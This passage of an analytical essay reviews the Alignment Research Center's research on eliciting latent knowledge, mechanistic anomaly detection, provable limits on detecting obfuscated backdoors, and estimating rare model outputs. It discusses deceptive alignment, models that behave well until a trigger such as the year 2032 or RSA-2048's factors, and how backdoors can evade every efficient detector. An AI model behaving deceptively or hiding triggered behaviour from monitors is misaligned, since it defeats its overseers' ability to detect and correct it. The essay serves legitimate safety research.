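The plan also depends on such explanations existing. A trained network predicts text far better than one with random weights, which would be extraordinary luck if nothing about its structure explained it. ARC is confident that something does because it believes, more generally, that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

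Gowers's example is π. Mathematicians think every digit appears equally often in it, although nobody had proved this when ARC wrote about it in early 2025. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits instead of 10, they would expect somebody to find out why.

A principle this vague is hard to argue about, so ARC looked for a version that could be true or false. Eric Neyman presents that version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, where every possible output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence, P(*C*), is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

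There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With *n* = 10, about a thousand of the million or so inputs should produce such an output, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, which fully explains why it has the property.

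ARC conjectures that there is always an explanation of some kind. More exactly, it conjectures that there is an efficient checking program V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice π, and that

- for every circuit with the property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π does.

("Reasonably short" means that the length of π grows no faster than some power of the circuit's size.)

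This was ARC's third attempt. The first used circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so this is no coincidence, and V could also succeed by trying a few random inputs. The second used circuits with 2*n* inputs and *n* outputs, and the coincidence was that they never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helped, but the constant circuits were still a problem. Reversible circuits avoid both problems. Like the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue, ARC worked out why each version failed and used the answer to choose the next.

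The result is much more definite than anything in the 2021 report. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change research direction. Jacob Hilton of ARC thought it would have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits turned out to have the property P fairly often, because P would no longer be a coincidence. That danger seems to have passed, since another group has proved that the outputs of these circuits are nearly independent.

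But ARC is unlikely to have to pay up soon. It expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics. Disproving it would also be extremely hard. If the conjecture's 99 per cent were raised to 100 per cent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that any true claim that a single counterexample could refute has a short proof. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false, but proving that is a famous open problem, and anyone who refuted ARC's weaker conjecture would also have solved it. A refutation that relied on some widely accepted assumption would be easier to find. ARC also says it would revise this version of the conjecture if someone found a trick that made it trivially true.

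Outside ARC, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a neural network version of the conjecture in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They show that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which is even more common, meets it only if one subtracts a constant from it. They propose using these networks in place of reversible circuits. They say that if the conjecture were false, this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and people should expect to find them in AI models.

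### Catching the thief with an explanation

Christiano's plan for ELK, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag cases where a model produces its usual good result for an unusual reason.

1. The owner collects cases in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is safe.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation for why the predictor so often forecasts an undisturbed diamond in these cases. The forecasts have a lot in common that needs explaining, since millions of pixels form the same object, several cameras agree about it, and it stays the same over time.
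3. The AI proposes a new plan, and the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe.
4. The algorithm checks whether the old explanation covers this forecast too. If it doesn't, the owner rejects the plan.

If the predictor works by simulating physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the picture doesn't change, but the atoms weren't stable, so the explanation fails. It also fails if the robber hacks the camera, because the light no longer comes from the diamond. It fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind.

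The owner doesn't need to understand the explanation, and nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. Christiano hoped the same method would catch an AI that behaves well in training just to avoid being shut down, because its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal would have different causes.

Tampering might still have a small chance of happening in the training cases, and a thorough explanation would then include it as one of the reasons the diamond looks safe. The owner therefore picks a small number ε, larger than the share of cases that tampering could account for. Any part of the explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good reasons. The algorithm flags a new case if at least one such part fails to cover it. This table uses invented numbers, with ε set at 1 per cent:

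| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Could the explanation leave it out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | Accepted |
| The usual lock stops the thief | 4.6% | No | Accepted |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.3% | Yes | Flagged |
| The AI uses an ingenious new defence | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |

The last row is a serious problem, because the owner wanted a clever AI so that it could come up with ingenious defences. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver objected that important cases are typically like this one, in that people want the AI to do something for an unusual reason.

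Christiano had seen the problem and suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When an ingenious defence works, the camera and the plate both give the right readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who tampers with both has to fake each reading separately. So the algorithm should trace the two readings back to the point where their causes meet, and accept a plan if that point is the diamond.

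But the readings in the tampering case also have a common cause, the thief's decision to tamper. The method has to ignore that connection, because it was rare in training, while keeping the one that runs through the diamond. This looked plausible to Christiano for simple explanations, such as those from cumulant propagation. He set the question aside until ARC knew more about what its explanations would look like.

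The algorithm also has to find the explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible. He was still optimistic, partly because in the cases where it looked impossible, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn the direct translator, even from perfect labels. There might be no approach to ELK that works in such cases. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means accepting that a worst-case solution may not exist.

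### On the back burner

Others soon tried simpler kinds of anomaly detection, as Mallen and colleagues did with their quirky models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) ran a broader test, trying many features and scoring rules on models of the same kind. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. These detectors look for unusual activations rather than checking a heuristic explanation, so the mixed results are little evidence about whether ARC's own plan would work.

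ARC hasn't got far enough for anyone to test that plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer says he thinks the hope is sensible when stated in English, but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't begin to say how it would work and didn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well at all. He marks anomaly detection as optional in his list of what ARC needs to align a powerful AI.

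Winer was writing on his own behalf, not ARC's, but four years earlier this had been ARC's plan for solving ELK, and about a third of its research had gone into working out how to use explanations to that end. He also acknowledges that, in other parts of the programme, ARC has no complete way of describing the structure that makes a network behave unexpectedly, and doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. He says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

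### Around the counterexamples

Most of the counterexamples from 2021 describe a bad reporter that training might prefer to a good one. The new plan has no reporter to train, so it no longer matters whether a human simulator is simpler or faster than a direct translator. The plan also doesn't need labels for cases that people can't understand, only a set of cases with little or no tampering. Most of the breaker's arguments therefore don't apply to it, though ARC didn't show that they were wrong.

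Some of the old difficulties return in another form. A predictor with alien concepts may have an equally alien explanation, and although nobody has to read it, an algorithm still has to find it with a reasonable amount of computation. The method also depends on which parts of an explanation the algorithm may leave out. If it could choose freely, it could always find a part that fits the training data and covers any new case. Christiano recognized this and said that choosing parts had to be more like picking terms from a sum, but he didn't have a general rule to ensure it.

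The new approach also has a narrower goal. A reporter was supposed to answer any question about the vault, while an anomaly detector only raises an alarm. That may be enough to reject a dangerous plan, but it won't tell the owner where the diamond went. The method with two sensors was supposed to recover some of the reporter's ability to answer questions, but ARC postponed it. So ARC bypassed the counterexamples partly by replacing ELK with a narrower problem, and by 2026 it was concentrating on another problem, estimating a network's behaviour from its weights.

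By Lakatos's standards, the turn to heuristic explanations was still one of the better moves in the programme. In 2021 the builder needed a new penalty for each new kind of dishonest reporter, whereas under the new approach a fake diamond, a hacked camera and an AI waiting to betray its owner would all be the same kind of anomaly. The move also led ARC to problems that matter outside ELK. Mathematicians had long used the presumption of independence without a general theory of when it is valid, and such a theory would be valuable even if it didn't help with AI. This counts in the search's favour, because ARC came to the problem by trying to say what a reason was.

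ARC also took a greater risk of being proved wrong than before, but not on the claim that ELK needed. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist. It could be true even if nobody can use an explanation to tell a stolen diamond from a safe one, and ARC has never made the claim that explanations can be used this way precise enough to refute. Christiano said in 2022 that if anomaly detection proved unworkable, ARC would probably stay interested in the general direction. Critics of worst-case theory had complained about this kind of commitment, and Winer largely agrees with them about this part of the programme.

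## Two results of 2024: detecting backdoors and estimating rare outputs

ARC never made its plan for anomaly detection precise enough to test, but in 2024 it published papers on two narrower problems that it could state exactly. One is how to recognize an input that triggers a hidden change in a program. The other is how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in samples. Neither problem involves a reporter, so the papers are a good test of whether ARC's search produced anything that has value apart from ELK.

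### A game with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, while leaving its behavior on other inputs almost the same. In 2022, cryptographers showed how to plant backdoors that nobody can find by inspecting the model alone. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore give the defender the easier job of deciding whether a given input is the trigger. They define this job through a game with four steps.

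1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class. Each function in the class answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
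4. The defender receives either *f* with a new random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each half the time, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D.

If *f*\* breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins whenever *f*\* is the function selected. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ only at the trigger and call either one the original, and no defender could do better than guessing.

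Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and ε is 1 per cent. In one class, every function has a cut-off and outputs 1 for the numbers at or above it. To change the output on the trigger, the attacker must move the cut-off past it, which also changes the output for every number in between. With only ten changes allowed, this works only if the trigger is among the 20 numbers nearest the cut-off, or 2 per cent of the time. Even a defender who always answers "no backdoor" wins 99 per cent of games.

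If the class contains every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, the defender can only guess. The attacker can toss a coin to set each of the thousand answers, then flip only the answer on the trigger, and the result still looks like a thousand coin tosses.

The two classes differ in their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. It is 1,000 for the class of all patterns and 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off answers 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one.

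Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension *d*, the highest win rate a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". So the win rate approaches 100 per cent exactly when ε becomes very small compared with 1/*d*. Their proof also gives constants. The defender can guarantee at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and some attacker can hold any defender to 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, or to ½ if that is higher. For a class with *d* = 101, this gives:

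| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84.85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The defender's method comes from earlier work on poisoned training data. The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and evaluates it on the given input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if most of the learned functions give a different output from the suspect function. This works because a small sample will probably miss the altered inputs. When ε is 1 in 10,000, each round uses 2,000 samples, so the chance of including an altered input is at most 20 per cent.

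### Learning, obfuscation and a defence that looks inside

The learning step in that proof can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any desired confidence in polynomial time, with running time growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The defender only has to do this when the attacker's ε is below a limit that shrinks polynomially with the input length.

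They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, a standard idea from learning theory. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in it and, with high probability, find a rule that is almost always right. They prove that every such class is efficiently defendable, since the defender can use the learning algorithm in each round of the vote.

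The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. With overwhelming probability, the table yields a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The proof is a little disappointing, because any two functions in this class disagree on about half their inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to plant. A modified version does allow backdoors, but the defender can detect them by checking whether the function treats the given input as a special case. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the converse also fails without the table, provided there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

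The main negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that if two circuits behave identically, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their rewritten versions apart. In 2021, cryptographers described one that relies on well-studied assumptions.

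The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The original circuit is an obfuscated version of this function. After learning the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key, so it still computes the function on every other input but reveals nothing about the function's output on the trigger. The backdoored circuit uses the punctured key and stores the wrong answer for the trigger separately.

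A third circuit shows why the defender can't detect this. It uses the punctured key but stores the right answer, so it behaves exactly like the original, and the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in one stored bit, and without the full key the right bit looks as random as the wrong one. A polynomial-time defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

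In 2022, ARC had used an obfuscated human simulator to defeat some contest entries. In this game, it could prove that obfuscation defeats every efficient defender. But the theorem covers the class of all small circuits, so a defender may still do well against a narrower class.

Decision trees are one such class. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect backdoors in trees of polynomial size in about the time it takes to evaluate one tree. The defender only has to count the bits the tree checked and flag the input if there were too many.

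Suppose that the trees have at most 100 leaves, that ε is just under one in a million, and that the defender rejects any answer that took ten or more checks. A random input needs that many checks less than 10 per cent of the time, because at most one input in 1,024 reaches each leaf at that depth. If both the original and the backdoored tree needed at most nine checks on the trigger, at least one input in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, would match the trigger on every bit that either tree checked, and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs. That is more disagreement than ε allows, so at least one tree must have made ten or more checks on the trigger, and it is usually the backdoored one.

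This defence is closer than the voting method to what ARC wanted from heuristic explanations, because it uses how the function arrived at its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic". They also describe an obstacle, found by Thomas Read, to extending the idea to Boolean formulas. Read constructed a backdoored formula that disagrees with the original on exactly one input, although on random inputs every gate receives every combination of bits at least an eighth of the time. A natural defence, looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination, would therefore miss the backdoor. A defender might first simplify the formula, which exposes a part that is almost never active, but nobody had shown how to do this in general.

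### A model that behaves well only when tested

ARC studied backdoors because it was worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. Hilton's (2024) talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* explained that current alignment methods improve average behaviour but give few guarantees about the worst case. In the analogy, D stands for the training distribution, *f* for a model that really is cooperative, *f*\* for the deceptive model, and the trigger for a situation in which the deceptive model decides that training is over.

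According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC theorem seems at first to be good news. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters. If a deceptive model misbehaved on a fraction of inputs much larger than one over that number, it would also misbehave during training, and training would correct it. So ε should be small enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win.

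The analogy breaks down because in deceptive alignment the model's own reasoning picks the trigger, rather than chance. The voting defence also learns new models from scratch, and if ordinary learning produced a deceptive model once, it might do so again. ARC recognized both problems and thought the defence probably relied on the flaw in the analogy. It doubted that training would produce anything as precise as a punctured and obfuscated pseudorandom function, but pointed out that most trained networks are already very hard to understand. It hoped that a defender who could watch the whole training process might get round the obfuscation.

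*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on watermarks and adversarial attacks, later compared its definition with ARC's. It fixes the distribution and lets the attacker choose particular inputs, whereas ARC lets the attacker choose the distribution but not particular inputs, so neither definition is harder for the defender in every respect. At about the same time as ARC, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) studied how to remove a backdoor without detecting it, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They show that, without assumptions about the distribution, removal can't in general be faster than learning a clean function from random examples.

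*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) showed that a common kind of attacker, one who plants a backdoor only by choosing labels for training examples, can't achieve the same cryptographic protection. If training can learn the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. ARC's theorem still holds, because ARC's attacker writes the function directly. Kaneko's result also offers little reassurance about deceptive alignment, since nobody has a labelled set of situations in which a deceptive model would turn against its users.

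The obfuscation theorem is more general than any counterexample in the 2021 report. If its cryptographic assumptions hold, it rules out every efficient detection method for general circuits, including methods nobody has proposed. The theorems would remain true even if ELK turned out to be impossible. They came out of ARC's search because ARC was trying to define the kind of anomaly its explanations were supposed to catch.

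The paper made less risky claims. Its conjecture about one-way functions could be false, and ARC also asked whether a narrower class, circuits of logarithmic depth, is efficiently defendable. But settling either question would not show whether mechanistic anomaly detection works on neural networks, and ARC made no prediction about that.

### Estimating what sampling can't see

Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a hundred million. A test on a million inputs would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but in a billion uses it would happen about ten times. Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating the probability of such rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. ARC hoped eventually to train models so that this estimate fell, and so prevent failures that nobody had yet seen.

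In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small language models with one, two and four layers. The paper was ARC's first empirical one and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. In each, every token was independent of the others.

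For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the event and then corrects for having searched. Suppose an event has a chance of one in a million, and someone finds a new distribution in which it happens once in a hundred inputs. If each input that causes it is 10,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, each success counts for only 1/10,000. A thousand samples then give about ten successes and an estimate of

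10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

One version of the method chooses each token separately, according to how much it raises the target's score. The other changes one token at a time and can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or its output scores and extrapolate to rare events, without searching for an input that produces the target. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve. The more ambitious one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the presumption of independence. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones, and an efficient algorithm can count how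 many produce the target without checking each one.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

*r* − ln *r* − 1

where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, while one ten times too high costs only 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. An estimate of zero would cost an infinite amount. Some methods often returned zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

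Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell-curve method, which was barely better than always giving the best constant answer. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, choosing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and searching for combinations worked better on the larger ones. The ranking of the methods also varied a good deal between distributions.

### Why the loss matters

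This was the first published comparison of one of ARC's ideas with a standard alternative on real language models, and the alternative performed better. It did so by finding inputs that cause the bad output, much like red-teaming, the ordinary practice of trying to make a model misbehave. ARC wanted its approach to work where red-teaming fails. Wu and Hilton attribute a plateau in QLD's performance to its poor assumption that parts of an activation are independent. Two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and QLD cannot account for this.

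ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that search must fail in some cases. For example, a model could compute the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic code 256 bits long. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability as about one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random. A deceptive model might likewise respond to a signal that no tester could produce. A year later, Hilton (2025) still argued for looking inside models in *Low probability estimation*, using the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

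The reply is right about search, but it doesn't show that QLD or any successor would do better on a trained network with a hidden signal. ARC also acknowledged that it hadn't tried more advanced sampling methods, which might have beaten QLD by more, because it was more interested in extrapolating from activations. ARC would surely have treated a win for QLD as evidence for the method, so the loss should be at least weak evidence against it.

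David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year, is more critical. In a discussion of the result, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, he calls it "a negative result about our agenda", though not a conclusive one. In a longer post, *Low Probability Estimation*, he describes a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If they are independent, the chance of all three is

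(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²

But the properties may well occur together in real prompts, and the model's internals may not show how often. According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model itself knows. He says he never fully understood what this meant, even while working there. He argues that if it means extracting the probability a scheming model uses when it plans, then ARC is back to eliciting latent knowledge.

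Matolcsi also recalls an old counterexample of Christiano's, a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number. Any distribution that testers construct in advance will almost never include the right factors. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would then be too small for training against it to have any noticeable effect. ARC agrees that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

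### What others did with the benchmark

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused ARC's distributions and true probabilities and found that the ranking of the estimation methods depends on how they are scored. They object to ARC's adjustment because it uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest events, while QLD tends to give estimates that are too high. They designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can penalize high and low estimates about equally. Under this loss, QLD scored better than both kinds of importance sampling on the two-layer model.

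They also introduced a method that works on activations and reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, thirty steps, each with a probability of one half, lead to an event with a probability of about one in a billion. Under the roughly symmetric loss, this method beat all of ARC's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better under losses that heavily penalize underestimates.

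These findings weaken the negative result, but they do not show that heuristic explanations succeed. The new method uses the model's internals, as ARC recommended, but it still relies on sampling and on an assumed distribution of activations. Estimates of the true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest outputs, because ARC's 4.3 billion runs would contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a typical error of about 48 per cent.

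Others have studied harmful outputs, which matter more than a single token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question many times. They use importance sampling with a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, which cites Wu and Hilton, describes measuring failures in a blended model that fails often and extrapolating to the real one. Both methods make failures common enough to observe, so they continue the approach that beat QLD.

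The SHA-256 example is a good counterexample in Lakatos's sense, because it defeats every estimator that has to find an input causing the event. But it doesn't show how to build a better estimator, and the experiment didn't rule out any class of methods. The result has clearly been useful independently of ELK. Wu and Hilton gave other researchers a precise problem, a set of known answers and several methods to beat, and Parulekar and Liu used all three. ARC's search led to the problem quite directly, since QLD was an attempt to apply the presumption of independence to a trained network.

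The rare-output experiment was also a test that ARC's ideas could fail, which ARC had seldom run before. Wu and Hilton compared a method based on those ideas with alternatives on problems where the answers were known, and published the result when the method lost. But ARC hadn't said beforehand what a loss would mean, and afterwards it continued in the same general direction. In his 2025 talk, Hilton went on from rare outputs to the more ambitious claim that a method working from a network's structure should always be able to do at least as well as random sampling.

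## The matching sampling principle and its tests, 2025–2026

ARC calls this claim the matching sampling principle and has organized much of its research around it since 2025. Before then, ARC wanted good explanations of neural networks but had no standard for when one was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes sampling the standard and allows both methods the same amount of computation.

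ARC wants to use these estimates in training. A developer could build a second AI that judges whether a model's output is catastrophic, then use the estimates to train the model to make catastrophes less likely, including those too rare to appear in samples.

### What the principle claims

A single ReLU unit shows the difference between the two kinds of estimate. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are independent, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit's weight vector has length 2. The total then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the unit's mean output is

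2/√(2π) ≈ 0.798

Anyone who can read the weights can calculate this without running the unit. Someone who can only run the unit has to estimate it by averaging the outputs, which have a standard deviation of about 1.17. After 10,000 runs, the average still has a standard error of 1.17/√10,000, or about 0.012.

Large networks have no such simple formula, so the principle concerns approximations. Let M(*c*, *x*) be a computation in which *c* picks out an instance, such as one set of random weights, and *x* is the input to that instance. Write μ(*c*) for the mean output over random *x*, and σ²(*c*) for its variance. In its average-case form, the principle says that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G that takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of M, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

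mean over *c* of [G(*c*, ε) − μ(*c*)]² ≤ ε² × mean over *c* of σ²(*c*)

for every tolerance ε > 0. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has time for about 10,000 runs, and its squared error must average at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

A trained network is not a typical random one, so ARC's main version adds parameters θ, which can be as unusual as anyone likes, and a piece of advice π that describes their structure. For every θ there must be some π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that

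mean over *c* of [G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(θ, *c*)]² ≤ ε² × mean over *c* of σ²(θ, *c*)

within the same time limit. ARC's first attempt at this version left out *c*, which meant that the advice could simply state the answer. Now the same advice has to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. This was a good repair, because it closes the loophole with a condition that follows from what ARC means by understanding a network.

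Advice is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a third version, called "train and explain", in which every training program has a matching program that produces the advice in a similar amount of time. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### No guessing from samples

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC has no formal definition of the word. Michael Winer of ARC explains it as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, if a model does well on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot conclude from this that it does well on average. Nor can it conclude that two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 samples. The rule also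 covers anything derived from the model, so an estimator cannot avoid it by constructing a complicated object from the weights and sampling that instead.

Winer's example uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have scores that add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from a guess of 0, because neither score is favoured, and treats the scores as unrelated. The 1,000 checked scores therefore don't change its guess for the other numbers, and its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

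The mechanistic estimate is much better here. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average should be around 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003, while the sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.03. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't generalize from them.

The same rule can look perverse. Suppose a program takes *n* bits, a rough argument suggests that it always outputs 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. The mechanistic estimate of how often it outputs 1 is then only 100/2ⁿ. ARC accepts this because it thinks a program that always outputs 1 must have a short explanation, which the advice can supply. It wants an estimator that doesn't extrapolate from the tested inputs because a deceptive model might also behave perfectly on every input that anyone tries.

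### Why sampling might never win

ARC's argument for the principle relies on the idea that surprising behaviour has a reason. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits and, by a rough calculation, should output 1 half the time, but it does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference.

One possible reason is that parts of the circuit share inputs. A calculation that treats "*x*₁ and *x*₂" as unrelated to "*x*₂ and *x*₃" gives them a 1 in 16 chance of both being true. The real chance is 1 in 8, because *x*₂ appears in both. The advice could include information about this overlap.

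Alternatively, only the first ten bits may matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations may happen to give 1. The advice then only needs to identify those bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes that the rest are split evenly, which is slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC promises only to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

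The argument is appealing, but it protects the principle from refutation, because whenever an estimator loses to sampling, ARC can say that the advice left out some structure or that a better estimator exists. Researchers can still run a definite test on each architecture by measuring the error and computation of both methods and seeing which wins. ARC had no such test in 2021. The principle also has bold consequences. For instance, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and how the networks work, without having them play.

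### Products of random factors

ARC began with a problem in geometry. Given *k* random directions in *n*-dimensional space, how likely is another random direction to be within 90 degrees of all of them? For two perpendicular directions in a plane, the probability is one quarter. The general problem amounts to asking how often a single layer of ReLU units outputs only zeros.

The answer is the average of a product of *k* factors, one for each chosen direction. Each factor is 1 if the new direction is within 90 degrees of that chosen direction and 0 otherwise. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree *d*, where *d* is the largest whole number for which *n*ᵈ ≤ 1/ε². It then computes the average of the last polynomial exactly.

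Sampling takes time proportional to *kn*/ε², and ARC reports that its algorithm takes time proportional to

*k*(log 1/ε)²/ε²

with a squared error no larger than sampling's. In high-dimensional spaces this is faster, unless the required accuracy is extreme. ARC extended the method to estimate how often random logical formulas are true, and to estimate the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. (A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs.) The Alignment Research Center describes the methods that came out of this work as relatively general. But when ARC announced the results in 2025, it had no solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary bell-shaped distribution, or for directions that a learning algorithm had chosen.

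### Following a distribution through a network

The most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies an activation function such as ReLU to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the mean output of an MLP with random weights on random inputs without running the network. The method refines cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022.

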